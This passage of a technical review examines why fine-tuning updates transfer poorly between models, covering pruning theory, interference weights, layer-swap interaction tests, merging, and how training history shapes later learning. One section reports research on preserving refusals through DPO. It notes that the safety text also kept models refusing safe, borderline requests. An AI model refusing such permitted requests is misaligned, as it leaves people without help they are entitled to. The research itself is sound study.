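| Version of the target | Average accuracy | Share of the gain from direct fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 60.3 | 0% |
| Plain addition | 60.6 | 1% |
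| TransFusion | 61.5 | 4% |
| GradFix | 73.7 | 42% |
| THESEUS | 75.5 | 47% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 92.3 | 100% |

THESEUS recovers nearly half the gain by changing coordinates, so at least that much of the failure of plain addition came from differences in how the two networks store similar features. The remaining gap varies by task. On a test of car models, THESEUS slightly beat direct fine-tuning (88.9 to 88.1), but on EuroSAT it scored 68.4, compared with 98.7 for direct fine-tuning. Better matching might recover more, though increasing the number of batches from 20 to 50 added only 0.4 points in the wider model. Rotation also cannot supply features that one network has and the other lacks.

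The OLMo 2 checkpoints are better evidence that part of the effect is unrelated to coordinates. They come from a single run in which each neuron changed gradually from one checkpoint to the next, so large-scale reordering of the neurons is unlikely. Adding the M1 update to M5 still severely damaged M5.

Neuron order matters only when adding a stored update to a model. If we reorder a network's neurons and then train it on the same data, the gradients are reordered in the same way, so the network learns the same update in the new order. Neuron order therefore can't explain why the same fine-tuning recipe affects two models differently.

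Two models can also differ in the scale of their weights. In the two-weight model $f = w_1 w_2$, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ turns the starting point (1, 1) into (2, 0.5). If we convert the edit (0.1, 0.1) in the same way, to (0.2, 0.05), it has exactly the effect at (2, 0.5) that the original has at (1, 1). A gradient descent step from (2, 0.5) mostly changes $w_2$, while the converted edit mostly changes $w_1$. Alignment can therefore correct a stored edit for a difference in scale, but retraining with the same learning rate will still have a different effect.

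## How parts of a fine-tuning update depend on one another

GradFix adds some entries of an update to the target model and discards the rest. This works only if the entries it keeps don't depend too much on the ones it discards. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once, so a change to one weight may help only in combination with changes to others. Researchers first studied this kind of dependence in pruning, which removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller.

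### Pruning and the cross terms

Removing a weight is a weight edit that sets it to zero. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla used the second-order expansion of the loss to predict which removals would increase the loss least. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero. They also ignored the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian for a practical reason, since the full Hessian of their network had about 6.5 million entries. Under these assumptions, the predicted increase in loss from removing weight $i$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}w_i^2$, and the predicted increase from removing several weights is the sum of their separate increases.

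This leaves out the interaction between weights. Suppose there are two weights, both equal to 1, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 2, and the off-diagonal entry is $h$. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 1, and removing both raises it by $2 + h$.

| Off-diagonal entry $h$ | Cost of removing one weight | Cost of removing both | Cost of the second removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
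| 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When $h$ is 1.5, the two weights have similar effects, so removing the second raises the loss much more once the first is gone. When $h$ is −1.5, their effects partly cancel, so removing one leaves the other unbalanced, and removing the second then lowers the loss. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, warns that removing the least important weight could make the next one much more important.

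Le Cun and colleagues tested their predictions of how removing weights would change the loss on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. The predictions were good until they had removed about 800 weights, or 30%, after which the loss was higher than predicted. They attributed the gap partly to the off-diagonal terms, which matter more as removals accumulate because there is one for each pair of removed weights, and 800 weights form 319,600 pairs.

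A few years later, Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced a method called Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the off-diagonal terms. It also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each removal. With the best adjustment, removing weight $q$ costs

$$L_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

In the example with $h = 1.5$, the method removes the first weight and raises the second from 1 to 1.75, which reduces the cost from 1 to 0.44. With $h = -1.5$, it lowers the second weight to 0.25, and the cost is again 0.44.

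Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian for every problem they studied. In one test, they pruned a nine-weight network that computes XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon removed different weights. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still computed XOR perfectly, while the one pruned by Optimal Brain Damage could not relearn it with further training.

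These networks were tiny, and ignoring the cross terms seems to do less harm in some modern uses. *Beyond Size* (2023) ranks the weights of language models with a diagonal approximation and reports that this works well across more than 15 model families. However, *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) uses the cross terms to adjust the remaining weights. The two results are compatible because a rough ranking of weights can be useful even when it poorly predicts the combined effect of removing many of them.

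The same expansion applies to a fine-tuning update made of two parts, $a$ and $b$. Their interaction is approximately $a^{\top}Hb$, just as it is for an edit and a shift in the starting point. Unlike pruning, fine-tuning starts away from a minimum of the loss on the new data, so the gradient terms $g \cdot a$ and $g \cdot b$ also matter, and these add up. Halving the update halves the gradient terms but cuts the interaction to a quarter. The parts of a very small update should therefore act almost independently, but the parts of a larger one may not.

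### Superposition and interference weights

Weights also depend on one another because a network reuses them for many purposes. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap.

Suppose a network uses two numbers to represent three features, A, B and C, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron multiplies the two numbers by its two weights and adds the results. Adding 1 to its first weight raises its response to A by 1, but lowers its responses to B and C by 0.5 each. No change to these two weights can raise the response to A alone, because the three directions sum to zero, so the changes in response must also sum to zero. Fine-tuning could restore the responses to B and C by changing weights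 elsewhere. Someone who then copied only the change to the neuron would get its side effects without the changes that correct them.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) measured this kind of overlap in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. The model's components pass information through a channel of only 256 numbers. The researchers calculated "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of one component on another through that channel. An interference weight is a virtual weight that has no useful effect or makes the model's predictions worse.

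The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN", but the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight makes predictions worse whenever it affects them, but it seldom has much effect because other parts of the model outweigh it. Of the model's three main paths, the direct path ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path "ely" and the remaining path "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly well on all three paths and has the highest combined score.

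In another case, the researchers examined a feature that is active mainly at line breaks in computer code. A token's position has two large effects on this feature, one direct and one through attention, but they almost cancel, adding up to a roughly constant amount. If fine-tuning changed only one of these paths, the feature's activity could start to depend on the token's position.

Many of the virtual weights hardly matter. Removing the least effective 70% raised the log-loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, as one would expect after training.

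This is good evidence that interference exists in a trained language model, but it doesn't show how much interference affects fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and a developer can't edit one virtual weight on its own, because the model has about 331 million of them, more than 100 for every real weight. For example, changing a single number in the model's representation of "IN" can alter the direct effect of "IN" on all 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary.

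### Swapping the early and late layers

To measure how two parts of a fine-tuning update depend on each other, one can test each part with and without the other. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) splits the update between a network's early and late layers. Combining the early layers of either the base model or the fine-tuned model with the late layers of either gives four networks to test.

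Zhou runs both original models on the same prompt until they first disagree about the next token. He then measures how strongly each of the four networks favours the fine-tuned model's token over the base model's. The measure is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let $Y(U, L)$ be this difference for early layers $U$ and late layers $L$, with $B$ for the base model and $D$ for the descendant. The effect of switching to the fine-tuned late layers is

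$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

after the base model's early layers, and

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

after the descendant's own. The interaction is $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$, the same difference-in-differences that geneticists use for pairs of mutations.

In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, the fine-tuned late layers raised the logit of the fine-tuned model's token relative to the base model's token. The average increase was 0.759 when these layers followed the base model's early layers and 2.439 when they followed the fine-tuned early layers. The first increase roughly doubles the odds of the fine-tuned model's token relative to the base model's, while the second multiplies them by more than 11. The average interaction is the difference between the two increases, $2.439 - 0.759 = 1.680$. The interaction was positive in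 every pair, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53.

When the early layers came from the base model, replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones changed the most likely token in 48.6% of cases. It made the fine-tuned model's token the most likely in only 22.3% of all cases, so more than half of the changes led to another token. The late part of the update had a substantial effect on its own, but often not the same effect as in the fine-tuned model.

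### How the interaction varies between models

A large effect in the late layers does not always depend on fine-tuning in the early layers. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and 3.28 when they followed its own, so the interaction was close to zero. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already provide what OpenMath2's late layers need, though he did not test this.

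He also compared seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B on one set of 1,400 prompts, which included general questions, conversation and formatting tasks.

| Fine-tuned model | Interaction in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | +1.65 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | +1.73 |
| Tülu 3, final version | +2.20 |

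The interaction increased at each stage of Tülu 3, but this doesn't show that DPO or reinforcement learning creates more dependence than SFT. Each stage adds to the training before it and uses different data. Zhou also tested each model at the first token where its output differed from the base model's, so the tested tokens differ between models even though the prompts are the same.

Further training does not always create an interaction. Zhou trained two more copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one on code and one on biomedical text. Both improved at predicting text from their new domain, but their interactions on the common prompts were only −0.002 and +0.018. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was +0.28, so a test on general prompts can miss a dependence that matters in a narrower domain.

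These interactions are compatible with the successful transfer of Tülu 3 updates to another version of Llama, because that experiment moved whole updates and so kept the early and late changes together. Transferring only the late-layer changes could give a much worse result.

### Changing only the cue

The released models differ in many ways, so Zhou ran an experiment that changed only one. He used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer in plain text, JSON, XML and reversed text. One version of the training data used ordinary instructions to request each format, while the other used made-up codes such as "::DAX::". Both versions had 1,928 examples, with the same problems, target responses, optimizer and number of updates. Zhou repeated the training with three random seeds.

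| Model and seed | Interaction with instructions | Interaction with codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, seed 60 | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, seed 61 | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B, seed 62 | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 60 | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 61 | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, seed 62 | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

Using codes raised the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 in Llama (2.11 to 6.70). The models learned the formats about equally well, following the requested format at least 99.8% of the time in every run, and the updates were closely matched in size. Learning to give the same responses can therefore produce updates whose parts depend on each other to different degrees.

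This is probably because the base model can already interpret an instruction to use JSON, so its early layers provide useful information to the fine-tuned late layers. The codes mean nothing to the base model, and some of what it learns about them during fine-tuning may end up in the early layers. This makes the result less surprising, though the late layers could have learned to interpret the codes themselves.

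The negative interactions in Llama mean that the late part of the update helped more when it followed the base model's early layers than when it followed the fine-tuned ones. This could happen if either part of the update is nearly enough to produce the right format, so adding the other helps little. Two of the three Llama models trained with codes still had negative interactions, so a new cue increases the interaction without necessarily making it positive.

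Some of the increase depends on how Zhou measured it. He originally compared each target token with the base model's highest-scoring alternative for that prompt, but this alternative usually differed between instructions and codes. Before combining the results, he switched to an alternative chosen with one shared prompt. When he used only the logit of the target token, the average increase was still 4.13 in Llama but fell to 2.15 in Qwen, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero (0.06 to 5.05). More than half of the increase in Qwen therefore came from the alternative token. The experiment also covers only two models, one simple task and the first token of each response.

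### Objections to the layer-swap test

The interaction is unlikely to come from a mismatch in coordinates, like the one that disrupts update transfer between separately trained models, because each fine-tuned model comes from its own base. Zhou also checked this by finding the best rotation between the two models' activations on half of the prompts. On the other half, the average interaction was 1.609 without the rotation and 1.615 with it.

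The main tests divided the network at about 60% of its depth, but the average interaction was positive for every division from 40% of the depth to the final layer. It was much smaller (0.34) for the division at the final layer, which put most of the update in the early part.

The choice of tokens mattered more. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large as at the first one. The main figures therefore apply to places where the models clearly differ, and would overstate the interaction for an average token.

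The mixed networks also combine early and late layers that were not trained to work together, so part of the interaction may come from giving the late layers unfamiliar inputs. Mixing did not weaken the effect in OpenMath2, but its early layers may have changed less than those of other models. Zhou also did not let the mixed networks write full responses. The test measures how strongly two parts of an update depend on each other at one token, and it can't show how well a mixed network would work as an assistant.

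### Adding only the largest changes

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) divided an update by the size of each weight's change rather than by layer. They trained models to judge whether they could answer a factual question. Their score measures how well a model's "yes" or "no" distinguishes the questions it answers correctly from those it gets wrong, where 0 is chance level. After training, they applied only the largest weight changes to the original model.

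| Model | Original score | With the largest 10% of changes | With all changes | Share of the gain from the largest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1.02 | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 83% |

This shows that most of the changes are unnecessary for most of the gain. It doesn't show that the largest 10% act independently, because the researchers added them all together. Two changes that do nothing separately but raise a score by 10 points together would give the same result as two changes that contribute 5 points each. To tell these cases apart, one has to add each change alone.

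In the 1.5-billion-weight model, adding the largest 40% of the changes produced a score of 0.94. When the researchers started with the smallest changes instead, the first 60% had almost no effect. The smaller changes therefore did almost nothing with or without the larger ones, so the two groups barely interact, and any important interactions must be among the largest 40%. Park and colleagues suggest that the most influential changes may work in combination. They found these changes spread fairly evenly throughout the network, so an update restricted to a few layers would probably include only some of them.

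The training method may also explain some of the concentration. Park and colleagues repeatedly added random noise to every weight, tested the resulting models, and moved the weights towards the versions that scored best, without using gradients. Many of the small changes may be leftover noise. If the changes followed a bell curve centred on zero, the largest 10% would make up 44% of the update's squared length, and the largest 40% would make up 87%. Updates from ordinary fine-tuning may have a different pattern.

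### Adding several updates together

Developers sometimes merge models by adding several update vectors to one base model, hoping to combine the models' skills. Two updates can interfere even if they change different weights. In the two-weight model $f = w_1 w_2$, starting from (1, 1), adding 0.5 to either weight raises the output by 0.5. Adding 0.5 to both raises it by 1.25 instead of 1, because each change increases the effect of the other.

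Updates can also undo each other without interacting in this sense. If one update raises a score by 20 points and another lowers it by 15, a combined gain of 5 is exactly the sum of their effects, even though most of the first update's gain is lost. To distinguish this from an interaction, researchers need to test the base model, each update alone, and both together.

Lin and colleagues designed their OLMo 2 experiment to study transfer, but it also provides all four scores, measured on GSM8K. We can treat the weight change from pretraining between an earlier checkpoint and a later one as one update, and the mathematics fine-tuning of the earlier checkpoint as the other.

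| Checkpoints | Earlier checkpoint | With fine-tuning only | With more pretraining only | With both added | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 to M5 | 13.2 | 45.1 | 65.5 | 19.6 | −77.8 |
| M3 to M4 | 24.4 | 60.4 | 64.5 | 68.6 | −31.9 |
| M4 to M5 | 64.5 | 75.7 | 65.5 | 77.1 | +0.4 |

From M1 to M5, the two updates together left the model far worse than either did alone. From M3 to M4, the interaction was also strongly negative, but the combined model scored higher than with either update alone. Both updates taught mathematics, so their gains probably overlapped, and adding the separate gains would have given an impossible score of 100.5. From M4 to M5, the effects were almost exactly additive. Pretraining from M1 to M5 took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than typical fine-tuning, so merging two fine-tuning updates from one base may cause less interference than the first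 row suggests.

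## Models that test alike but respond differently to further training

The OLMo 2 checkpoints had very different scores before fine-tuning, so the same update unsurprisingly affected them differently. Matched checkpoints, with different histories but similar scores, provide a stronger test. A developer relying on those scores would treat them as interchangeable. If their scores diverge after identical training, the original scores did not capture a difference in their prior states.

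When models start with different error rates, the one that changed more in percentage points may not have changed more in proportion. Matching their starting error rates also removes this problem. If two models both start at 40% and one ends at 20% and the other at 10%, the second changed more on any scale that rises with the error rate. A model that starts with a higher error rate than another and ends with a lower one has also changed more on any such scale.

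A comparison of models that test alike depends on how well they were matched before further training. Noisy scores can agree by chance, and a test that every model fails doesn't show how they differ.

### Changing the last 1% of pretraining

Lu and colleagues made six branches from one partly pretrained copy of OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of that total, from a single type of text:

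- ordinary web text
- web text chosen with a different filter, known as DCLM
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text
- "normative" text about how AI models should behave
- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts

All six branches then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, followed by the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. The SFT data included refusals of harmful requests, so every branch learned to refuse. The preference pairs rewarded helpful answers and did not target safety, so any loss of refusals during DPO was a side effect.

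After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks. Their scores on instruction following and general ability were also within about a point of each other. The table shows how far each branch's refusal rate then fell during DPO, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Web branch | Safety branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
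| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety branch went from 1.3 points behind to 6.9 points ahead. About two-thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest-unsafe, which has only 200 prompts, but the other two benchmarks show a difference in the same direction.

The match after SFT was close but probably not exact. No branch differed significantly from the safety branch in a pairwise test, but a joint test of all six gave an F statistic of 3.3, just past the usual 5% threshold for three runs per branch. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the web branch started slightly ahead. The match on general ability is less informative than it looks, because the safety branch scored 24.8% on MMLU, about the 25% expected from guessing, and the other branches scored close to that. The three runs repeated only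 SFT, DPO and evaluation, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the final window were trained again.

Lu and colleagues detected refusals by searching the first 300 characters of each reply for ten phrases such as "I cannot". A reply can open with such a phrase and then comply, so they rescored the replies with WildGuard, a classifier trained to judge what a reply means. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of replies. The safety branch's average advantage across five benchmarks was 9.3 points by the phrase count and 8.2 by WildGuard. The researchers also found that 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts overlapped with the safety text, and excluded them from the results above.

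### Which text, and when

Extra pretraining of any kind may have helped a little. A copy that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT and DPO lost 37.8 points of refusal, 5.6 more than the web branch. DCLM and mathematical text protected refusals no better than ordinary web text did. Normative text had almost no overall effect, even though it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch probably didn't keep its refusals just because it had seen more refusal phrases to copy.

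The result for the synthetic educational text branch is harder to explain. After DPO, its refusal rate was statistically indistinguishable from the safety branch's, although its advantage on AdvBench was weak. Text about harmful requests may not be the only kind that helps a model keep refusing after further training.

To test whether timing mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both DCLM and safety text, in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 20.9 points in the branch trained on safety text last and 35.9 points in the branch trained on it first. Both had trained on the same text for the same number of tokens, so order alone accounted for the 15-point difference. The commutator predicts order effects for a few small steps, whereas each training phase here was 500 million tokens long.

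The advantage of the safety branch over the web branch also appeared with other kinds of later training and in Pythia, another open model with about one billion weights.

| Model and later training | Refusal lost, web branch | Refusal lost, safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on AI-scored preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo, DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
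| OLMo, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia, DPO on AI-scored preferences | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the two branches learned the new task about equally well, so the safety branch didn't keep more refusals by learning less. Accuracy on greatest common divisors rose from near zero to 59.4% for the web branch and 58.7% for the safety branch. In Pythia, the safety branch refused 4.7 points less often than the web branch after SFT but finished 10.1 points ahead, so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

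Protection was smaller when the same 500 million tokens came later in pretraining. Measured on the full sets of prompts, it was 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three runs, so it could easily be zero. Part of the fall at 4 trillion tokens is a ceiling effect, because both branches still refused more than 99% of AdvBench prompts after DPO. XSTest-unsafe left more room for a difference, but the safety branch's refusal rate there was 4 points lower than the web branch's.

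Lu and colleagues also shortened the window while keeping the starting checkpoint at 49 billion tokens. A window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but one of 5 million gave almost none. Both sets of results are consistent with protection depending on the window's share of all pretraining. If so, a model already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1%. Such a stage is feasible, since Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, but nobody has tested whether it would restore the protection.

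The safety text also preserved refusals that developers would prefer to lose. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline requests that models often refuse, refusal fell 13.5 points less in the safety branch than in the web branch, about the same as the safety branch's advantage on the unsafe XSTest prompts in the same evaluation. The two branches' replies differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by WildGuard. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse, with little sign that it made refusals more accurate. In Pythia, however, the two branches refused OR-Bench-Hard requests at the same rate after DPO, so the extra refusals are not inevitable.

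### Mixing later training data into pretraining

Developers can also add the data for a later stage to pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on a music dataset until they stopped improving, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. They varied how much of the music dataset they also mixed into pretraining, from none to one full pass, and used the same procedure for the later stages of every model.

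After the music stage, the models had nearly the same music loss. But after the chemistry stage, those that had seen more music during pretraining had a lower music loss, so they had forgotten less.

These models had also seen more music in total, which might explain the result. To rule this out, a second experiment showed every model each music example exactly once, either during pretraining or in the music stage. Moving more examples into pretraining now made the loss on music higher after the music stage but lower after chemistry. A developer who chose the model with the best music score at release would therefore choose the one that later fine-tuning damaged most. Feng and colleagues place the best split between the two extremes, at a point that depends on how much a developer values performance at release over performance after further training.

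Early exposure also improved the trade-off between old and new skills in models with one billion weights, and when instruction data replaced the music or chemistry data. All these comparisons use loss, because models this small score close to chance on many tests of ability. Based on a theoretical analysis, Feng and colleagues suggest that early exposure lets a network represent a skill in specialized features that later training disturbs less. The loss comparisons don't test this explanation directly.

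*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from DatologyAI, used a similar method but did not match the models on the skill it studied. The team pretrained models with one billion weights on 200 billion tokens, with 0% to 5% of the tokens drawn from a specialist dataset on chemistry, music or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned each model on the same specialist dataset, tuning the learning rate and stopping when the test loss began to rise. Before fine-tuning, the models had similar losses on general text, but those that had seen specialist data were already better at that subject.

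After fine-tuning, the best models with early exposure had specialist losses 0.8% to 2.0% lower than models without it, and they had forgotten less general knowledge. Much of this can be explained without a hidden difference in prior state, because a model that starts closer to its target needs less fine-tuning and so has less chance to forget. A closer start does not so easily explain why, at the same training loss on music, models that had seen the music data in pretraining had a lower test loss. One of them had seen that data about 33 times, yet it overfitted less than a model seeing it for the first time.

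Early exposure helped in both studies, whereas in Lu and colleagues' experiment, safety text lost its protective effect if other text followed it. These findings may not conflict, because the music data was mixed with general text and used again in a separate later stage, while the safety text came in one block followed by 500 million tokens of other text. Whether early data has a lasting effect may depend on how developers space and repeat it.

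Developers can also add such data during midtraining. Lu and colleagues cite *Model spec midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which trains models after pretraining and before alignment fine-tuning on synthetic documents about desired behaviour. These documents influenced how the models generalized from the later alignment data. An intermediate stage can therefore affect what a model learns from later training as well as how much it loses.

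### A strong model and a good learner

The type of fine-tuning a model receives can also affect how it responds to the next stage. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of preparing a small "student" model using a larger "teacher". In SFT, the student trains on the teacher's correct solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and training makes each token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely otherwise.

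Researchers trained some copies of Qwen3-4B-Base by distillation and others by SFT, using the same 14-billion-parameter teacher and almost the same mathematics problems. They then trained several checkpoints from each group with identical RLVR. The two groups started RLVR with similar average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks, with the SFT group slightly ahead. After 260 steps, the distilled checkpoints scored between 38.5% and 43.1%, and the SFT checkpoints between 33.4% and 36.8%.

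These ranges cover checkpoints saved at different points in preparation, not repeated runs with new random seeds. The amount of preparation also differed, because distillation used four answers per problem and SFT used one stored solution. Distilled models also finished ahead for two smaller students, but they had started ahead, so only the comparison with the 4-billion-weight student has matched starting scores. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation is better preparation because, like RLVR, it trains a model on its own answers.

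They then used distillation as the second stage and varied the preparation before it.

| Preparation | Accuracy before distillation | Accuracy after distillation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 29.2 | +10.3 |
| SFT, 25 steps | 30.7 | 29.2 | −1.5 |
| SFT, 75 steps | 31.3 | 34.7 | +3.4 |
| SFT, 150 steps | 33.4 | 35.3 | +1.9 |
| RLVR | 38.5 | 28.4 | −10.1 |

The student prepared with RLVR had the highest accuracy before distillation and the lowest after it. Its accuracy fell even as its predictions moved closer to those of the teacher, which had an accuracy of 42.1%. This is possible because distillation rewards agreement with the teacher on each token, not correct final answers. The student can lose its own working method before it has fully learned the teacher's.

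Acikgoz and colleagues distinguish a student's capability from its "distillability" and conclude that brief SFT before distillation improves distillability. Their final scores support this, but the student without SFT gained far more from distillation, and most of the SFT students' lead in final scores came from SFT. Two students prepared with 25 and 75 steps of SFT provide better evidence. They started distillation 0.6 points apart and finished 5.5 points apart, although each result comes from a single run.

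The order of the stages also seems to matter. RLVR followed by distillation ended at 28.4%, while distillation followed by RLVR reached at least 38.5%. However, the first and second stages used different sets of problems, so reversing the order also changed which problems each method trained on.

Accuracy before a training stage can still help predict accuracy after it. Among the distilled checkpoints, the one from step 50 of distillation had the highest accuracy both before and after RLVR. Later checkpoints had already become less accurate, and RLVR recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

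### Traces of training history inside a network

Two matched models that respond differently to the same training must differ internally, though not every internal difference changes how a model responds.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers to recognize handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same batches in the same order. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, in at most 10,000 updates.

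Mutlu compared their internal activity using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs. He subtracted the average alignment of two layers from 1, so a score of 0 means the arrangements are the same. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In a separate experiment, he continued the shared training of five pairs to 50,000 updates. Their average score rose from 0.153 at 10,000 updates to 0.190 at the end, so the longer training did not reduce the difference.

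The networks also gave different answers. After 10,000 updates, each network misclassified about 1.5% of images on average, and the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7%. Two networks can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so they shared few of their mistakes. Comparing individual answers would have revealed this difference, which was not visible in overall accuracy.

Small changes other than the order of the digits might also produce these differences. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training could lead an image classifier to a different solution. Isolating the effect of order would also require pairs of models that learned the digits in the same order but differed in some other small way.

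The activation function may help preserve the difference. The original networks used ReLU, which outputs zero and passes back no gradient for any negative input, so a neuron can stop learning. Mutlu replaced it with a version that lets a small gradient through and trained both versions at the same learning rate. After 50,000 updates, the average score was 0.115 with the replacement and 0.155 with ReLU. The score was lower with the replacement in all five pairs. A rank test gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs, so a firmer conclusion would need more pairs.

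Language models can also retain a record of when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six groups of facts in sequence. The facts described famous people under made-up names, so pretraining gave no clue to the order. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish names in the first group from names in the sixth. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on names not used to train it.

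The record of training order persisted through further training that did nothing to reinforce it. After 30 passes through all six groups mixed together, a newly trained probe was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes performed at chance if the groups had been mixed from the beginning, so the signal came from the order of training. Probes usually did about as well after the researchers balanced the groups on several measures of confidence, so confidence alone doesn't explain the signal. The researchers suggest that nothing in gradient descent pushes the model to remove a distinction that doesn't interfere with the task.

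A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to output which of two training stages a name came from. The model was about 80% accurate on names left out of that fine-tuning, so its own computations can use the information. The researchers don't claim that it does so in ordinary use.

It is harder to show that such a trace changes later learning. One test would be to run the same fine-tuning with and without the trace removed from the activations, and compare the results. In a limited test of how internal differences affect learning, Mutlu froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its features. With 50 examples of each digit, the classifiers for networks that had learned 0 to 4 first were 0.58 points more accurate on average. With 500 examples, the gap was 0.09 points. The networks'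 histories therefore had a small effect on learning when data was scarce, but because the networks were frozen, the test didn't measure how the whole network would respond to fine-tuning.

By contrast, the order experiment by Lu and colleagues shows that a network's training history changes its response to later training, but it does not identify what in the network carries that history.

### Would more tests have revealed the difference?

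Matched checkpoints' different responses to further training may be surprising only because the tests are too coarse to show how the checkpoints already differed. Lu and colleagues generated replies by always taking the most likely token, so a refusal counted the same however narrowly it beat the alternative. Suppose one model has a 95% probability of refusing a request and another has a 55% probability, so both count as refusing. If DPO divides the odds of refusal by three in each model, the probabilities fall to 86% and 29%, and only the first model still counts as refusing. Measuring these probabilities before DPO would have shown that the models weren't matched.

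This could explain some or all of the difference between the web and safety branches. Lu and colleagues looked for other explanations in one run of each branch and found none. DPO changed the weights by almost exactly the same amount in both, and their activations also shifted by similar amounts. A probe along an activation direction associated with refusal did not clearly separate them. None of these checks directly measures how narrowly each model refused.

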